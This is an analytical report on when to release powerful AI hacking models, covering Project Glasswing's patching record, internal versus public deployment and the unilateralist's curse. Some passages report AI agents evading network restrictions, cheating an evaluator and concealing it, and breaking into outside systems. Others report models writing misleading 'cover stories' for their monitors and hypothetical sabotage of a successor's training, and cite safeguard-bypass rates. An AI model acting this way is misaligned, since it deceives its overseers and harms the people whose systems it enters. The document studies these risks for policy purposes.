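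These figures describe one typical defender. If many defenders work at the same speed, 72 percent is also the average share of them who finish in time. The chance that all of them finish in time is much lower. For ten defenders who work independently and each need 63 days on average, it is about 25 percent with a 168-day window. This lower figure matters most when an attacker can do great harm through a single unprotected system. Commey's formula also leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the chosen defenders, either of which would reduce the chance of success.

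### Why speed can matter more than a longer window

If attackers are six months from reproducing the model and defenders need 63 days, defenders gain more from working faster than from having more time. With a 90-day window, their chance of success is 63 percent. Halving the time they need raises it to 82 percent, while never releasing the model to the public raises it only to 74 percent.

A longer window helps defenders more when attackers are slow. If attackers would need five years to get a substitute and defenders need one year, a 168-day window gives defenders a 35 percent chance of finishing in time. Halving the time defenders need raises this to 58 percent, while removing the time limit raises it to 83 percent. A holder whose rivals are far behind should be more willing to extend the window. In 2026, with open-weight hacking models only months behind, speeding up defenders will usually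 help more than extending the window.

A long window can be useful for reasons other than giving defenders time to finish. With Commey's illustrative inputs, the best length was 1.72 years, although extending the window from one year to 1.72 raises the chance that defenders finish first only from 70 to 72 percent. Nearly all the benefit of the extra months comes from postponing casual misuse and the permanent loss of control over the weights. The result was also close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

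Landolt and colleagues' game also suggests that patching speed matters. When they varied the success rates one at a time, the rates for testing and writing patches had the most influence on attacks and on the defender's losses. Patching is now slower than finding flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. In an article abstract reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), Melissa Hathaway calls for governments and companies to coordinate patching on a large scale and to invest in automated repair.

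A holder can help by paying for patches, lending engineers to small projects and choosing defenders who can both find flaws and deploy fixes. Commey recommends tying public release to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of to a date alone. But defenders have less reason to hurry if release waits until they are ready, and Google Project Zero set deadlines because of this problem. A holder could combine the two approaches by setting a date and allowing a short extension when important patches are nearly finished.

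No realistic head start is long enough for infrastructure that goes unpatched for decades. A better AI model may find a flaw in the software, but if the software's developer has gone out of business, there may be nobody to release a patch. The operator then has to replace the equipment, disconnect it from the internet or prepare to work without it, and can start before anyone other than the model's holder has access to the model.

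## What happened when defenders got Claude Mythos Preview first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also had no safeguards strong enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs.

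Anthropic described only a few flaws, all of which already had patches. One, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. For many unpatched flaws, the company published a hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Readers can't practically recover the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that the company had written the document by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real.

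### Who got access and who did not

The eleven named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners could use the credits to write patches, but not to pay volunteer maintainers for their time.

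On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. It acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Many of the others would benefit only indirectly, when a partner fixed software they used.

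Z.ai publicly argued against Anthropic's approach. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it said advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, and presented its own model, GLM-5.3, as a challenge to restricted access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

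If the weights came out on that schedule, the first partners had about 20 weeks from the April announcement until a comparable open-weight model was available. The organisations that joined in June, including the power and water companies, had about 12. They probably needed more time than the software companies, because their equipment is harder to update.

Adding partners also gives outsiders more ways to reach the model. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance per month of letting an intruder use it. Over three months, the chance of at least one intrusion is 14 percent with 50 organisations and 45 percent with 200. Anthropic required the new partners to meet security standards, and because it hosted the model, it could cut off an intruder's access.

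In May, Anthropic said it would offer models of this class to the public once it had far stronger safeguards. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on some tests, was already public by then, and another competitor's model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger programme that let security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer filters. The programme had three levels of access, and the original partners moved into one of them.

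### What defenders found

By 22 May, Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

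Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical. One serious flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

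### Why fixing fell behind

The table tracks Anthropic's open-source scans. The May figures for reports and patches come from Openwall (2026), which quotes Anthropic's public dashboard. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
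| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Most of the possible flaws have not reached a maintainer. Before reporting one, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write the report. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, or about one in six. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

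Maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to design a patch. Several told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that uses Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's 271 fixes are another example.

In October, Anthropic launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that the company had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. This removed Anthropic's bottleneck but gave the maintainers more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had reviewed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he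 had confirmed six as low severity.

A much smaller project got better results by checking more carefully before reporting flaws. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) describes using AI to search for flaws, then verifying and reporting 120 of them in 15 open-source projects. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a small team can choose projects that respond quickly, but it suggests that maintainers are more likely to act on a report with good evidence.

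Another, less worrying explanation for the low share of patches in November is that Anthropic sent more than half of its reports after early September, so many maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally have to produce a fix.

### 217 fixes or 629

The security company VulnCheck was much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted the entries in the ledger, the list where Anthropic publishes its hashes, and found 5,276 after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193. Only 15 entries had changed to "fixed" since early September.

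The dashboard gives 629 patches for the same date. Cornelißen explains that it counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report, whereas VulnCheck used the status in the ledger. The dashboard's count rose by 208 between early September and November. Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck analyses, had noticed the mismatch in September and thought the records were poorly reviewed.

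The larger number is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck itself had found 442 public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, and software makers usually publish such a record when they release a fix. But most of the reported flaws still had no known fix.

VulnCheck also misread the ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a flaw that the company had already recorded itself, so most of the duplicates reflect poor record-keeping. Garrity did find 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

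### What the counts leave out

Neither total measures how serious the flaws were. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws might shrink considerably if checked the same way, although the partners were examining their own software and may have rated its flaws more accurately.

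The totals also omit most of what the partners did. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, Anthropic's ledger doesn't include the fix. The 217 fixes therefore reflect Anthropic's open-source work, not the results of Project Glasswing as a whole. Neither the ledger nor the dashboard records whether users have installed the patches.

The attacks that early access prevented are even harder to count, because nobody sees an attack if defenders fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws with public records, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the low number could mean either that the programme worked or that the flaws were never worth attacking.

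### When a fix reveals the flaw

Patches from Project Glasswing's partners can also help attackers, especially when an open-source project publishes a fix in its code before the finished update reaches users. Anthropic tested this risk by giving Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches and 21 for the core of Windows. The model built eight working attacks from each set. Reading a Windows patch used to require scarce expertise because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code.

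Epoch AI's October test on Firefox with GLM-5.3 succeeded six times at about $1,000 each, but those figures understate the difficulty. According to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the whole project cost more than $100,000, including failed attempts and building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, non-public flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The researchers spent about as much trying to attack Chrome and failed.

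Still, the model needed less than two days for each success, and no company offering access to it blocked the work. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, which may not be fast enough. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them. They take no position on whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Real attackers also move quickly once a flaw is public. In November 2026 VulnCheck published many flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. It also set up decoy servers running the vulnerable software. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived within a day and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 over the next 23 days. The attackers may not have used AI, but a clinic that updates its software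 once a month would have been exposed for most of that time.

A head start therefore helps people who get updates quickly more than those who don't. When a browser maker finds and fixes 271 flaws, users who update that week are safer. Users who wait may be in more danger than before, because attackers can study the fixes to find the flaws.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Sometimes a flaw leaks before there is a fix. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The flaws had already leaked. OffSeq's decoy servers received the first request that looked like an attack about 16 hours before the patch, according to its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

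InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. The attacker may have learned of them from the leak or found them independently. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers knew of the bug before it became public. That earlier secrecy protected nobody, because the maintainers had not fixed the bug.

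Some attackers had started work before system operators had a fix to install. With an ordinary patch, attackers start when the fix appears, and operators can already install it. InfoQ describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and whether it had installed. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks went offline. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed.

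The disaster many people expected had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, but found no mass exploitation and no confirmed public report of a break-in at a real organisation. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easier to attack. Attackers could exploit the flaws, but not yet reliably on ordinary servers.

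Confirmed damage followed on a smaller scale. By 29 October, one security company had seen at least six successful attacks, and another alleged that a Chinese group had broken into servers with links to the US government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). A day later, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had taken full control of some Palo Alto Networks firewalls, but of no site running WordPress, the popular publishing software.

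Palo Alto Networks had been one of Anthropic's first partners, and by May it was releasing more than five times its usual number of patches. Its firewalls were still vulnerable because they contained PHP, which outside developers maintain. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) describes a survey of security notices from network equipment makers. Of the 38 notices announcing fixes for flaws that attackers were already using, 33 concerned third-party software. After PHP's developers release a fix, customers have to wait for each equipment maker to build its own update.

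These flaws remained in some of the world's most widely used software after six months of early access to Mythos Preview. That is weak evidence against the programme, since nobody expected it to find everything, but good evidence that defenders need more than 20 weeks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass exploitation doesn't settle that question, because rapid patching may partly explain it.

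### What would have happened otherwise

The open release of GLM-5.3 at the end of August is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened if Anthropic had decided differently. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little had changed since that release, and that if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". In his view, there would have been more attacks, but they would have accelerated an existing trend.

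A quiet September doesn't show that releasing Mythos Preview in April would have been safe. By late August, defenders had spent 20 weeks using the model to fix their software, and an April release would have come before those repairs. We would expect a quiet September if the model had never been very dangerous, but also if the head start had worked.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the model was never very dangerous and that it was dangerous but the head start worked. They give a quiet September a 90 percent chance in the first case and a 70 percent chance in the second. Seeing a quiet September should raise their confidence in the first explanation only from 50 percent to about 56 percent. The mild outcome is better evidence about releasing such a model after months of preparation than about releasing it without any.

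In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to the question after PHP2Shell and several other serious flaws led people to speak of a "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the earlier claim but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive and difficult changes ahead. The post gave more credit to people who had warned of a new period of instability, but still objected to predictions that the model would cause an "actual disaster" in the wrong hands. It also noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone who can break into Firefox through a web page, for example, still has to get people to visit the page.

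Anthropic's own assessment is more favourable to its decision. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote on 29 September that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start before comparable models arrived. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. This supports Anthropic's expectation of a dangerous open model, but it doesn't show how much safer the head start made anyone. Anthropic is also judging its own decision and a competitor's product, and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, similarly benefits from scepticism about its rivals.

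Keeping Mythos completely secret would have hurt defenders, but perhaps less than the totals suggest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. Anthropic agreed in May that public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. As a rough comparison, Mozilla found 271 flaws with Mythos but would have found fewer than 27 at the rate it achieved with Opus 4.6. Some of that gap may reflect a more thorough search, and the comparison covers only one browser. GPT-5.5 was public by May, so Mozilla might also have used it to find many of the remaining flaws a few weeks later.

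Secrecy might have slowed rivals too. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to Mythos, so the April announcement may have encouraged the company to build a hacking model or to publish the weights. If the announcement brought that release forward by a month, defenders had 20 weeks instead of about 24.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar products whose makers got access at different times. If companies that joined in April suffered fewer successful attacks in the autumn than similar companies that joined in June, the extra eight weeks probably helped. The comparison could still be biased, because Anthropic gave access first to the companies whose software it considered most important, and attackers may have focused on the same software.

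## When the holder keeps using what it withholds from the public

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but kept using it internally. Its staff had been using a first version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A holder can therefore look cautious while still gaining from the capability. States do this too. After 1945, the United States kept the design of the atomic bomb secret and went on building bombs.

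Private use is especially valuable to an AI company because staff can use a model to help build a better one, by having it write code, generate training data and run experiments. Private models also produce results in other fields. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

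The investment firm Situational Awareness estimated in a leaked letter that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of 2026 (quoted in AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). These figures are not Anthropic's own.

### How far ahead the private models are

AI companies have long used models before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). It kept o1, a model much better at some kinds of reasoning, secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. Redwood judged that competition had since pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them.

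The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts the company's public and internal models on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability.

Brinton's forum post of 24 November, *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when users lost access to Claude Fable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a gap of about 7 points on its own index corresponded to three months and was similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. If the two scales are similar, Anthropic's staff were about two months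 ahead of the public on average.

The true gap may be larger, because the chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and some researchers probably had it earlier. The figure covers only one company and mostly reflects tasks with clear answers.

The same gap in months matters more when progress is faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a three-month gap amounts to nearly six months of progress at the old pace. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers.

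### The case against long private use

The argument has four premises:

1. Private use concentrates power in the company that has the model.
2. It hides problems that wide use would reveal.
3. It leaves legislators unaware of what exists.
4. It speeds up the next capability, so the gap grows.

If these claims are true, a company that keeps a powerful model to itself for a long time may do more harm than one that releases it.

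Release would only partly reduce the concentration of power, because an outside business with the same model would still have far less computing power to run it on. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who loosely put the AI companies' advantage at 10,000 times. Anthropic could therefore give everyone its best model and still get much more research out of it than anyone else.

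There is good evidence that private models can cause trouble. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, so a model withheld from the public harmed an outside company. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), AI policy researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". But the OpenAI agents caused this damage during training and testing, before any decision about release, so a rule against long private use would not have prevented it.

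According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal duties begin when a company releases a system, and governments lack basic information about what companies do with models before then. METR's findings show that governments can miss an acceleration in AI progress as a result. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress had not otherwise changed. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included.

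Even a company that reports on its private models may leave a misleading impression. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

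The evidence that private use speeds up the next model is suggestive but uncertain. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. The public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and that danger is real.

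Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow. To release a model, a company has to build filters, user interfaces and secure hosting, and teach the model skills its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work slows down development of the next model, and as the next model becomes more valuable, income from the current one matters less.

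In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly answered whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half thought companies would keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Some interviewees also saw pressures against secrecy, such as the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting about new abilities.

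### Proposals to tie internal use to public release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called for legal limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

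Patel, a podcaster, replied on 2 December that the model should be in public use during the wait. Under this proposal, companies could not use a model to help build its successor until it had been public for at least 90 days. A company could still take time before release to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it for this. In November, Brinton had proposed the simpler rule that companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development.

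*Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that a company not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. It argues that a model that automates AI research can shape the goals of its successors. By the time the company checks a later, more dangerous model before release, it may be too late to correct those goals.

Alongside a delay to its next training run, Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The experiment does not require the company to release the model.

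The table compares the rules for a company that needs 60 days to prepare a release. Days count from the end of training.

| Rule | Model may help build its successor | If the company never releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Amodei's proposed law | Day 60 to 90, or later if the agency extends the wait | The same |
| Brinton's proposal | Day 60 | Never |
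| Patel's proposal | Day 150 | Never |

The main difference, shown in the last column, is that a waiting period alone slows private use but doesn't stop a company from keeping its best models private permanently.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the waiting periods. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the longer delays assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

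In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, the experiment delays it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether. Lifland is more favourable and sees the experiment partly as practice for a longer wait.

Patel's rule would give a company a strong reason to finish its safeguards, because its own research would have to wait for them. But it might also lead the company to declare a model safe too early. With the 60-day preparation time in the table, skipping a month of safety testing would let the company start building its next model a month sooner. So the rule would work much better if somebody outside the company checked the safeguards.

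### The case for keeping a model private

If a company withdraws a hosted model, users keep any exploits they have already built and any instructions they have saved.

Release also gives rivals more of the model's answers to use for distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* says faster AI research elsewhere is plausibly the biggest drawback of release, although it guesses that the benefits are greater. Patel's exception for AI research would help only partly, because a model that refuses to design a training run can still give good answers in mathematics or programming that a rival can learn from.

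The essay also accepts that delay probably reduces misuse over the next weeks or months. It says the effect in later years is less certain, because wider use helps society understand the risks and gives more defenders access. It also warns that a company that holds models back for a long time may eventually release a much more capable one all at once, before people have had a chance to adapt.

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI now believe the strongest internal models may be too dangerous to release at all, according to the sources who spoke to Mills. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them. One solution under discussion is to keep the best models inside the companies and sell products based on them.

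Mills's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how common these problems are. If the sources are right, their fears are also a reason not to use the models internally, because a model that deceives its monitors is untrustworthy even if only employees can use it. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted this point, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### A model safe for 2,000 employees but not for the public

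Suppose a company says its new model is safe for 2,000 vetted employees but not for the public. Whether this makes sense depends on why the model is unsafe.

The danger of a model may come from its users. Suppose one person in a million would use it to try to cause mass deaths, and the company's filters stop 99 percent of those attempts. Among 100 million members of the public, 100 would try and one would get help. Among 2,000 employees, the expected number who would try is 0.002, even before vetting. The company can then reasonably trust its staff with a model that it would not release.

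Patel thinks this reasoning fails because a company has to solve the problems of public release before it can trust a model to build its successor. If its monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, they can't catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model either. This is a good reason to distrust weak monitors, but it doesn't cover every case, because a model that faithfully follows instructions is much more dangerous with a malicious user than with a careful researcher.

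If the danger comes from the model itself, vetting the employees doesn't help. Suppose the model sabotages one task in a million, and each of the 2,000 employees gives it 500 tasks a day. It will then sabotage one task a day on average, and that task may involve its successor's training data or security. For this kind of danger, Patel is right that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous for AI research.

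Public use could reveal such a fault sooner. If 100 million people each gave the model five tasks a day, it would sabotage about 500 tasks daily, and somebody would be more likely to notice. But a model that misbehaves only when it can influence its successor would cause no trouble in public, because ordinary users never give it that chance. AdamYedidia, who otherwise supports Patel's proposal, also doubts that a period of public use without incident is strong evidence that a model is safe for AI research.

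Vetting the 2,000 employees does not inform legislators or spread the benefits, even if the employees are completely trustworthy. Outside evaluators can help inform legislators. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that giving access to a few outsiders loses most of the benefits of full release.

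When the danger comes only from users, the company could let its staff and selected defenders use the model to repair software, and let evaluators study it. It could also wait until the public version has adequate safeguards before using the model to build a successor. Patel's rule would allow all of this, since it restricts only work on the next model. The company would lose time to rivals that did not wait, which is why Patel wants the rule to bind the whole industry.

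## Who decides when several people could release it

One company's restraint achieves little if a rival releases the same capability. When any of several groups could release it, it becomes public as soon as one does. The group most optimistic about the outcome therefore decides for everyone, even if all the others think releasing it is a mistake.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Something similar happened with GPT-2 in 2019, when Leahy decided not to publish his copy but two students at Brown University released theirs.

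### How the number of holders raises the risk

In the model, N holders each consider the same release. The release has a true value V for the common good, which is the same whoever does it and is negative if the release does more harm than good. Each holder's estimate of V equals V plus a random error, and a holder releases if its estimate is positive. The model assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and that every holder wants what is best for everyone.

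If p is the chance that one holder wrongly judges a harmful release to be good, the chance that at least one of them releases is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing the technology. With five holders, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^5, or 77 percent, so the chance that at least one releases it is 23 percent. That rises to 40 percent with ten holders and 64 percent with twenty, even though each holder is as careful as before.

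Moderately harmful releases are the hardest to prevent because holders misjudge them more often than severely harmful ones. Suppose holders' errors in estimating a release's value follow a bell curve, and its true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each holder then has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the release for a beneficial one. If four holders judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake and releases the technology is about 50 percent.

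Auctions have the same problem. The winning bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so tends to pay too much. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to get further from the truth, even though its average estimate tends to get closer.

### When any one holder can block a release

The curse is reversed when a step needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

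The table compares four rules for five holders. Each holder has a 5 percent chance of judging a harmful release beneficial, and the same chance of judging a beneficial one harmful.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release happens | Chance that a beneficial release doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder can release | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |
| One chosen holder decides for all | 5% | 5% |
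| The majority decides | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any one holder can block | About 1 in 3 million | 23% |

A veto makes most sense when a mistaken release would be very harmful and impossible to undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. It makes much less sense for a warning to hospitals, because people could die if the warning is wrongly blocked, while an unnecessary warning would waste some staff time.

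### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position follow a "principle of conformity". Anyone acting for the common good should become less willing to release or block something alone, until such actions are no longer too common in the group. They suggest three ways to do this.

The holders can share their evidence and reasoning if they know who the others are, have time to talk, and can keep the discussion from spreading the dangerous information. Even then, they may disagree.

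A holder that cannot talk to the others can require a higher estimated value before it releases. It sets this threshold by asking how good the release would look if every other holder had judged it harmful. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of possible releases vary as much as the holders' errors do. The best threshold is then 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two holders and 1 for four. With four holders, using this threshold instead of zero lowers the chance of a release whose true value is one standard deviation below zero from 50 percent to 9 percent. An equally beneficial release still happens 94 percent of the time. But each holder has to know roughly how many others there are and quantify its own uncertainty, which Bostrom and colleagues doubt people can usually do.

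The remaining option is to let the group, or one member of it, decide. Holders can still disagree with the decision as long as they comply with it. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias, though that person could still be wrong. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or predict how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They resumed under guidelines set at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

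Deference works only if everyone who could release the capability complies. National laws are not enough when several countries have it, because the most optimistic country may allow the release. Deciding who should vote is also hard. A vote among holders leaves out the people a release would affect. It also leaves out those who could have built the capability but thought it too dangerous, so the result may lean towards release.

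### Dependent judgements, shared bias and lone disclosers

Holders' errors are rarely independent, since they read the same research and may rely on the same tests. Suppose that a shared mistake misleads all five holders 4 percent of the time, and that otherwise each has about a 1 percent chance of making its own mistake. Each holder is still wrong 5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one releases is 9 percent, compared with 23 percent if their errors were independent. The curse is therefore weaker than the simple formula predicts. But a majority vote is also much less useful, because the majority is wrong 4 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent. If the holders all trust one flawed test, a different test would help them more than another vote.

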